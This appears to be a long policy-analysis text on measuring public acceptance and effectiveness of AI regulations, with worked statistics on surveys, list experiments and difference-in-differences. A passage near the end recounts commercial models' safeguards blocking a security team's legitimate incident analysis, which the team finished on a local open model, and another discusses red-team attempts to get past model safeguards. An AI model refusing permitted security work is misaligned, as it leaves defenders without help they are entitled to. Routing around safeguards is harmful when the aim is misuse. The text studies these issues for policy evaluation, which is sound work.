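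Researchers should report the four answers separately instead of averaging them into a legitimacy score. Suppose a developer gives the aim five out of five and the legislature's right to decide one out of five. Her average is three, the same as someone who has no opinion on either. If people score the aim low but the right to decide high, the law is unpopular but they will probably tolerate it. The reverse is more worrying, because explaining the law's benefits will not win over people who already agree with its aim. The answers on process may show what would help, if Tyler is right that fair procedure builds legitimacy.

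Before describing the law, the survey can also ask whether people have heard of it, and it can offer "not sure" as an answer. A third of Annenberg's respondents were not sure who should lead on regulation, and reporting only the other two-thirds would make public opinion look much more settled than it is.

Finally, the survey can test whether support drops when people are told how the law may affect adults. A random half of respondents could read that the law protects children from certain chatbot features, while the other half read the same text plus a sentence saying that adults may have to prove their age. If support is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second, a quarter of the law's support depends on people not thinking about the proof-of-age requirement.

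### Whom to ask, and when

A rule's heaviest burden often falls on a small group, and an ordinary poll will include few of its members. Suppose a state passes a law restricting companion chatbots, which 5% of its adults use every day. A random sample of 1,000 adults will include about 50 daily users, so the margin of error for that group will be about 14 percentage points. If 40% of daily users and 80% of everyone else accept the law, the poll will show 78% acceptance overall, and few people will notice how much lower it is among daily users.

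Researchers can solve this by interviewing far more daily users than their share of the population would justify. Interviewing 500 of them reduces the margin of error to about 4 points. When calculating the statewide figure, researchers weight these users back to 5% of the total so that the extra interviews don't distort it. For New York's law, the groups to oversample are teenagers, adults who use companion chatbots, and developers. For chip controls, they would include data-centre operators in Malaysia and Brazil, whom an American poll would not reach.

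The best time for the first survey is shortly before the rule takes effect. New York's law begins on January 1, 2027, so researchers who want a baseline there have only a few weeks left. They could survey people again after three months, when most have encountered the rule, and after a year, when some of the novelty has worn off. Surveying a few hundred similar people in a neighbouring state would help show whether opinion changed because of the law or because of other news about AI.

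It is better to question the same people each time, because this measures change more precisely. If half of respondents accept a law and each survey questions 1,000 new people, the margin of error for a change between two surveys is about 4.4 points. With the same 1,000 people it might be 2.4 points, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between their two answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in early 2026 to 68% in the summer. A change that small could easily be chance if the two surveys reached different people.

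Surveying the same people repeatedly also shows who changed their mind. If acceptance stays at 70%, it could be that nobody changed their mind, or that a tenth of the public turned against the law while another tenth came to accept it. But people drop out, and those angriest at the government may be the first to stop answering its surveys. Researchers can check for this by comparing the first answers of those who left and those who stayed. A survey run by an independent university may also get franker answers than one run by the regulator.

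### Signs in what people do

Surveys are occasional, and people don't always do what they say they will. Behaviour can give warning between surveys, but every sign of rejection also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Usually early or late? | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Early | A faulty age check is locking out adults | Read a random sample and sort it by reason |
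| People share tools for evasion | Early | They want convenience, or use the tools for something else | See whether they say that the rule is wrong |
| Lawsuits | Early | A company is protecting its income or wants an unclear term settled | Read the grounds and find out who is paying |
| Officials do not enforce | Late | They lack staff, or have found few breaches | Compare with similar laws that the same office enforces |
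| Repeal bills | Late | A legislator wants publicity, or the rule costs too much | Count the sponsors and read their reasons |

Early signs that the public doesn't accept a rule are noisy, but they leave time to change it. Searches for VPNs rose within days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, for example. Later signs, such as actions by officials and legislators, are stronger evidence because acting carries some risk for them, but by then it may be too late to save the rule.

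Complaint counts are misleading if the number of affected people changes. Suppose a regulator receives 200 complaints in January, when 20,000 adults go through an age check, and 600 in June, when 100,000 do. Complaints have tripled, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. A lack of complaints doesn't prove acceptance either. In Australia, children had little reason to protest against a ban while most of them still had their accounts.

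Each month, researchers could read a few hundred forum posts about evading age checks and record whether each one merely explains how to pass for 18 or urges readers to defeat the check on principle. If appeals to principle become more common, rejection of the checks is probably growing.

Acceptance is hardest to measure among officials, because few will openly say that they are ignoring a law. Researchers can survey investigators anonymously, asking separately whether they consider the law rightful and whether they have the staff to enforce it. If investigators consider the law rightful but lack the staff, it needs a bigger enforcement budget rather than a better justification.

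### Lobbying and loud minorities

Organised campaigns can make a small group look like the public. If a regulator receives 10,000 comments on a proposed rule and 9,000 of them use a letter from a chatbot company's website, it should not count those 9,000 as independent opinions. It should not discard them either, since real customers may have sent them and agreed with what they said. The regulator could contact a random 200 of the senders and ask whether they sent the letter, whether they agree with it and whether they use the product. It should also survey customers who did not write in.

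Campaigners for restrictions can mislead in the same way, for instance by publishing a poll that offers alternatives chosen to favour their side. Before relying on a poll, a regulator should find out who paid for it and read the full wording of the questions.

Social media exaggerates the views of people who post a lot. If 5% of users hate a law and post about it 20 times as often as everyone else, they will write just over half of all the posts about it:

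(5 × 20) / (5 × 20 + 95 × 1) ≈ 51%

Posts can still show why people object, and which workarounds they use, but they are not a reliable guide to how many people object.

A representative sample solves this problem because the researchers choose whom to ask, and a person who posts 20 times a day is no more likely to be picked than one who never posts. The AP-NORC survey that Labow reports used such a panel. Many cheaper surveys, including the AI Policy Institute's and Lundgren and Tallberg's, use online panels that people sign up for. Researchers can adjust the results to match the population, but the adjustment may rely on very few people. In India, only about 5% of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample had little education, and some respondents counted 17 times as much as the average respondent. If those few people were unusual, they would skew the Indian results.

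### When people hide what they think

Even a perfectly representative survey gives the wrong result if people are afraid or embarrassed to be honest. An American parent may not want to tell an interviewer that she objects to a law protecting children. In China, where the government limits children's gaming hours, a parent might worry about who will see the answer.

A list experiment lets people express such a view without revealing it. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 Chinese parents into two equal groups. The first group sees four statements:

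- Schools set too much homework.
- Schools set too little homework.
- Children should learn to cook.
- Every child should learn a musical instrument.

The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "Parents, not the government, should decide when children play online games." Parents in both groups say only how many of the statements they agree with, not which ones. A father who answers "three" therefore does not reveal his view of the gaming limits. Agreeing with all five would reveal it, but hardly anyone will do so because the two statements about homework contradict each other.

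If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.45, the fifth statement must account for the difference:

2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35

So about 35% of parents think the decision should be theirs. If only 15% say so when an interviewer asks them directly, about 20% of parents are hiding their view.

Protecting parents' privacy in this way makes the estimate less precise. If the standard deviation of the answers is about 1, the margin of error is 9 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 44%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 8,500 parents in each group. Researchers also can't tell which parents object, although with a large enough sample they can compare groups, such as parents in cities and villages.

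Careless answers can make a list experiment find support that does not exist. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 39% of respondents failed a test that told them to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. The test was demanding, and most who failed it were probably not answering everything at random. But if 39% of the parents did pick a number at random, the second group's average would be higher because its list is longer, and the experiment would find about 20% support for a statement that nobody agreed with. To guard against this, researchers can add an attention test. They can also run a second list experiment in which the fifth statement is certainly false, such as a claim to have been born on the moon, because any measured support for that statement would be error.

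Fear can distort the result in the opposite direction. Parents who do not believe the promise of privacy may give a low number to be safe, so a small difference between the groups would not prove that parents approve of the limits.

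## How to monitor outcomes and tell the two failures apart

In April 2026, two members of the House introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, which would require the State Department to report what officials originally wanted from each American chip control aimed at China and whether it is achieving its national security aim. The main controls were already three and a half years old. More than two years earlier, Senators Romney and Hassan (2024) had asked Congress's audit office to assess how well the controls worked.

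These questions are much easier to answer if someone writes down a rule's aims and starts collecting figures before it takes effect. Otherwise, officials may no longer agree on what they wanted in 2022, and nobody can go back and collect the missing figures.

### Preparing before the rule starts

A hypothetical state law forbids copying a living person's voice with AI unless that person has recorded their consent. Voice-cloning services have to check for the recording. Legislators want the law to reduce phone scams in which the caller sounds like a relative in trouble.

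The evaluators first choose an outcome to measure. Because most copied voices are harmless, they choose the number of scams using copied voices that are reported each year per 100,000 residents. Choosing an outcome is harder for long bills with many aims. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores how strongly a policy's text emphasises aims such as safety or national security. The tool could help evaluators list a bill's aims, though it does not assess whether a policy works.

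The next step is to measure a baseline before the restriction takes effect. When EU officials evaluated a directive on noise, they had no earlier impact assessment, so their baseline was the first set of measurements that countries took under the directive, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018). The evaluation would therefore miss anything the directive had achieved by then. The auditors also found that nine of 34 recent EU laws had no clause requiring member states to monitor them.

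A baseline should end before people start reacting to the rule, which may be well before it takes effect. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department made its 2022 chip rules enforceable before public comment had ended, to prevent stockpiling. If an evaluator includes weeks of stockpiling in the baseline, the later fall in sales will look larger than it was.

The evaluators should then publish their analysis plan, as the Australian team did. Someone who checks 14 unrelated outcomes, and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, has a 51% chance of finding at least one "effect" of a law that does nothing. A published plan lets readers see when an evaluator has reported only the favorable result.

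The plan should also state what result would count as failure. For the voice law, the target might be 25% fewer scams than without the law, with anything less than a 10% reduction counted as failure. A small study may not be able to distinguish a 5% reduction from a 25% one, so the plan should count a result as undecided when its margin of error includes both success and failure.

### Three ways to estimate the counterfactual

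These are the invented figures for reported scams per 100,000 residents:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 (first year of the law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 32 | 40 | 42 |
| Similar states without it | 27 | 35 | 45 |

The law may have prevented six scams in the state, even though the number rose from 40 to 42. Scams had risen by eight the year before, and would have reached 48 if that trend had continued. This before-and-after method works best with a long, steady history and an outcome that responds quickly. It goes wrong if anything else that affects scams changed in 2028.

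Something else apparently did, because scams rose by ten in the states without the law. Comparing the changes in the two groups, which statisticians call difference-in-differences, takes this into account:

effect = (42 − 40) − (45 − 35) = 2 − 10 = −8

By this estimate, scams would have reached 50 without the law. They reached 42 with it, so the law prevented 16% of the expected scams but missed the target of 37.5. Its effectiveness score is (50 − 42) / (50 − 37.5), or 0.64.

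The method assumes that scams would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the law. Nobody can check this for 2028, but scams rose by eight in both groups in 2027, which is reassuring. The assumption fails if the law drives scammers to target people in other states. If this caused three of the ten extra scams in those states, the rise without the law would have been seven. The law would then have prevented only five of 47 scams, or 11%, which is barely above the failure line. If publicity about the law leads more victims to report scams, the law will look less effective than it is.

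When no single place is similar enough to compare, evaluators can combine several into a synthetic control. For example, a weighted average of the scam rates in three other states, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, might closely match the rate in the state being studied for years before its law. The same weighted average then estimates what that state's rate would have been in later years without the law. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 100%, so the average cannot match a state whose rate is higher than all the others or lower than all of them.

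Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used this method in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* to study the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent. The House passed the bill on April 28, 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down. On each of three other sites, the researchers compared the sections where people shared or requested fake sexual images with a blend of the site's other pornographic sections.

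On one site, the section for fakes received 737 more posts a week than its stand-in over the next five months. MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so that site alone may have gained more than the closure removed. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had targeted each of the other sections. The section for fakes diverged the most of the 27, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. On the forum 4chan, they had only ten sections to rank, so even the largest divergence would happen by chance 10% of the time.

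This is good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the law or the closure made it rise. On the site with the extra 737 posts, the gap began to open in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time of a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content. AI image tools were also improving, which would increase posts in the sections for fakes but not in the others. The data also stop in September 2025, before the Act required platforms to remove images on request.

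### Which method suits which rule

A staged release is the easiest restriction to study, because the company can choose by lottery who gets the model first. If 400 software teams qualify and the company picks 200 at random, it can compare how many serious flaws each group repairs over three months. The comparison measures how much early access helps defenders, but not how much the delay holds back attackers.

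A company that gives some countries access before others allows a comparison between them, even without a lottery. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used such a comparison to study a petition website that offered a built-in AI tool in some countries but not in others. People with the tool wrote longer and more complex petitions, but measuring only the writing would have missed that these petitions did no better.

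Withdrawing a model from one country also lets researchers compare people there with people elsewhere, as economists did with Italian programmers and other Europeans when Italy blocked ChatGPT. The Fable 5 order did not allow this comparison because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

Evaluators could still use the dates. If software projects repaired flaws more slowly after June 12 and recovered after July 1, the two changes together would be less likely to be a coincidence than one change alone. Evaluators could also compare projects that had used Fable 5 heavily with those that had not. But the model had been available to the public for only three days, so few projects can have come to depend on it.

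Chip rules are the hardest to study. Every country buys from the same few suppliers, so a worldwide rule leaves no unaffected country for comparison. No combination of other countries' AI industries would resemble China's either, because only the United States has a larger one, and the controls affect its companies too. Evaluators have to rely on trends and a range of plausible counterfactuals to estimate the effect on Chinese AI as a whole.

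Part of the November 2026 rule could be easier to study because it added five countries and left out others. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, trade data can reveal evasion through third countries, so evaluators could compare server shipments to China from listed and unlisted countries. They should also report total shipments, because smugglers can switch routes. If shipments through listed countries fall by 100 and shipments through unlisted countries rise by 100, the comparison gives an effect of −100 − 100 = −200, even though China gets as many servers as before.

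### Indicators for AI rules

Black-market prices are a quick measure of how scarce restricted chips are. If a chip costs $30,000 in the United States and $45,000 from an unofficial seller in China, the premium is 50%. A rising premium may mean that enforcement is working or that more companies want the chip. A falling one may mean more smuggling, cheaper rental abroad or the release of a newer chip. Tracking the number of chips that arrive also helps explain a rise. If the premium rises while fewer chips arrive, enforcement is probably reducing supply, but if both rise, demand is probably growing. Neither figure measures what Chinese companies achieve with the chips they have.

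For a rule that delays access to a model, the obvious indicator is the time until an equally capable model is freely available. The most relevant estimates for Fable 5 concern hacking:

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months behind |
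| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with the strongest closed American models | "Significantly less capable" |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025, so the time available to defenders seems to have shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses a different set of tests and reports a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, where the lag was four months.

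CAISI's findings are compatible with AISI's. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's shorter tests as a closed model from February. But in April two closed models made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen, and AISI's July figures cannot show how long open models will take to match them. The method in *How far behind are open models* has a similar limit. It records a gap only when an open model closes it, so the average gap can look small while the newest one is still growing.

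The lag also differs from the time it takes a particular attacker or defender to get a model they can use. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a model in which each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate. With illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. The share that has found a substitute after one year is then

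attackers: 1 − e^(−0.95) ≈ 61%

defenders: 1 − e^(−0.70) ≈ 50%

At these rates, withholding a model hinders defenders more than the attackers it targets. It can still be worthwhile because it also stops casual attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Commey stresses that nobody has measured the real rates. Some groups may be unable to run even a published model. The developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Evaluators should therefore record when each group can actually use a model, as well as its release date.

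Incident reports measure harm more directly, but they depend on people noticing and reporting incidents. If there are 100 incidents in a year and companies report 20% of them, the regulator sees 20. A new law might reduce incidents to 70 and, by requiring reports, raise the share reported to 50%. The regulator would then see 35, a 75% rise in reports even though incidents fell by 30%. To correct for this, the regulator could audit a random sample of companies each year and estimate how many incidents companies failed to report.

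A controlled trial can test whether a model helps novices do harm. Researchers randomly assign half the participants to use the model and the other half to use only ordinary web searches, then give everyone a harmless task that requires similar skills. If eight of 75 people succeed with the model and four of 75 succeed without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +14 percentage points, so the model might help a great deal or not at all. Trials also go out of date quickly, and a few weeks in a laboratory are a poor guide to what a determined person could do in a year.

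None of these indicators can show directly that a rule has prevented a rare catastrophe. A novice who completes one laboratory task, for example, is still a long way from a working weapon. Similarly, if testers try to get past a model's safeguards 300 times and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, attackers who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by making more attempts, but only for the kinds of attack they have thought of.

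### One evasion rate, two explanations

Evasion and repeal are common to both kinds of failure, so neither is enough for a diagnosis. Imagine that in the first year of the voice law, 30% of the people who copy someone's voice do so without recorded consent. Some fake the recording, and others use a downloadable program that doesn't ask for one. Evaluators learn this from an anonymous survey, but the rest of the survey could look very different:

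| | Evasion for convenience | Evasion on principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who evades | Mostly people making birthday videos | Mostly satirists and podcasters |
| Main reason they give | The check is slow or keeps failing (80%) | The state has no right to license speech (70%) |
| How they behave | They keep quiet about it | Many publish guides under their own names |
| Their support for the law before it began | 68% | 30% |
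| Evasion when the check takes 20 seconds instead of five minutes | Falls from 30% to 12% | Falls from 30% to 27% |

If the left column is accurate, most evaders accept the law and would follow it if the check worked properly. If the right column is accurate, 21% of all users (70% of the 30% who evade the check) are defying the law because they think it is wrong, which is probably enough to call this a legitimacy failure.

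The last row is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the reasons people give. Someone who skipped the check out of impatience may claim he did it on principle. Evaluators get these figures by offering the short check to a random half of users and seeing whether they evade less. Asking people for their views before the law takes effect also helps, because they have no evasion to excuse yet.

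The evaluators also cannot tell from the evasion rate whether the law works, because scammers are a tiny share of the people who copy voices. With 30% evasion, the law could stop every scam or none, depending on how many scammers evade it. The evaluators still need the scam figures, which show a reduction of 11% to 16%. That makes the law weak, but it has not failed by the standard they set.

The order of events also matters, because either failure can lead to the other and leave an unpopular law and plenty of scams. If 70% of residents support the law at first, and support falls to 50% after newspapers report that scams are continuing, poor results probably reduced support. If only 45% ever supported it, and police were reluctant to enforce it from the beginning, public rejection probably came first and made the law less effective. To check whether results affect support, evaluators can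 show the latest scam figures to a random half of survey respondents and compare their support for the law with the other half's.

Most of the public probably does not reject the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though the people who went on posting may. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of the law, surveys in several countries show that people overwhelmingly condemn making and sharing sexual images of others without consent, although some are more lenient about viewing them. The researchers also found no sign that the three sites were taking images down. Stricter enforcement is therefore more promising than trying to persuade the public.

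What lawmakers do after a repeal can indicate why they repealed the rule. If they adopt a gentler rule with the same aim, as Congress did with seat belts, they probably objected to the method. If they adopt a stricter one, they probably thought the old rule was too weak. If they do nothing, their motive is less clear, so surveys from before the vote and the reasons lawmakers gave in debates matter more.

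### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

If people evade the voice law on principle, heavier fines may only give the satirists more to criticize. The state could publish its evidence that copied voices lead to scams, and explain why it chose consent checks over milder measures. It could let people who cannot get consent appeal to an official who must answer within ten days. It could also exempt clearly labelled satire. Scammers could imitate that satire, so evaluators should check whether any scams come through the exemption.

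Exemptions can also make a rule more effective. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company's security team asked commercial models to help analyse records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Commey suggests an emergency mode for security teams whose identity the provider has already verified, with a record of everything they do and a review afterwards. This would address a legitimate complaint and help the people the safeguards are meant to protect.

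If people mostly evade the voice law because the check is slow, the state should make the check faster. Explaining why scams are bad would achieve little, since these people already agree. If scammers use downloadable programs, inspecting commercial services more strictly will not help much. The state could instead redesign the rule around a later step in the scam, for example by requiring banks to delay large transfers to new recipients. If the rule covers the harmful activity but companies are ignoring it, the state should enforce it. If redesign and enforcement both fail, legislators should repeal the law, even if it is popular, because it burdens people without reducing scams.

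When a law has both problems, it makes sense to start with changes that address both, such as a faster check, and to wait before raising penalties. Each change also tests the diagnosis. If evasion barely falls after the state speeds up the check, inconvenience was probably not the main reason people evaded the law.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Officials have reasons to avoid finding out that a rule has failed. Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese point out in *Closing the regulatory cycle?* that an evaluation may lead to changes or a repeal that officials don't want. Lawmakers can require an evaluation by a certain date (a review clause), or write the law so that it expires unless they renew it (a sunset clause).

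Review clauses help get laws evaluated, but officials often miss the deadline. In *Enforcement tool or strategic instrument?*, van Voorst and Mastenbroek (2017) found that the European Commission evaluated only a minority of major EU laws, though a clause requiring an evaluation made one more likely. The European Court of Auditors found that 69 of 85 reviews were late, by just over a year on average.

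Britain generally requires a review of any significant regulation within five years, but fewer than 40% get one on time, according to the government watchdog RPC's *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025). The RPC began publishing each department's record in 2025. The number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April to 47 in December, but the RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that it was still 47 the following May. The think tank SMF notes that British departments face no consequence for ignoring the requirement. In Australia, where the prime minister makes reviews a priority and late departments can expect public embarrassment, nearly all reviews are on time.

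A timely review is useless if nobody acts on it. In November 2013 an EU review acknowledged that laboratory tests might understate how much cars pollute on real roads. The Commission's analysis for a new emissions proposal two months later did not take this into account, and in September 2015 the "Dieselgate" scandal over car emissions broke. RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many British reviews that recommended well-supported changes but led to nothing. It proposes that each recommendation have a named official, a timetable and a way to track progress.

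A sunset clause is harder to ignore, because the law ends if lawmakers do nothing. In Israel, temporary laws rose from 3.5% of all legislation in the first parliament to 15.4% in the nineteenth, and most of those studied expired (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*). But the study challenges the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation, and a law can expire without anyone having found out whether it worked.

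Research on American states is more encouraging, but it measures economic results rather than the quality of evaluations. Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study of sunset laws from 1963 to 2022 that used difference-in-differences and synthetic controls. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that such laws seem to bring meaningful gains when the threat of expiry is credible. It recommends requiring legislators to vote for any renewal, with no automatic extensions.

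Sunset clauses may also make a rule more acceptable. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) study their use in controversial laws, where the clauses can reassure critics that they will have another chance to argue their case. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with such clauses are more likely to pass. This effect depends on trust, which critics will lose if lawmakers always renew temporary laws without looking at the evidence.

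AI software, including voice cloning, could change beyond recognition before the rules on it can be evaluated. Under the Commission's guidelines, an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data. If the voice law starts in January 2028, those data will be complete at the end of 2030. If analysis and debate then take six months each, the law should not expire before the end of 2031.

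Evaluators can deal with this by checking the early steps, such as compliance and substitution, every six months and saving the full evaluation for later. They can also agree on events that would trigger an immediate review. For decisions to withhold a model, Commey suggests a review if new foreign weights appear, the cost of running models falls sharply, there is evidence that people are removing safeguards, or promised protections are not deployed.

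Whether a restriction should lapse when lawmakers miss its expiry date depends on which mistake they could undo. If a ban on publishing dangerous model weights lapsed for a day and a developer published them that day, renewing the ban would not bring back the copies. Lawmakers could allow such a ban one 60-day extension, which would protect against an accidental lapse without letting them avoid the vote for years. An order to shut down a model on a company's own servers can safely expire by default, because the government can issue another one the next day.
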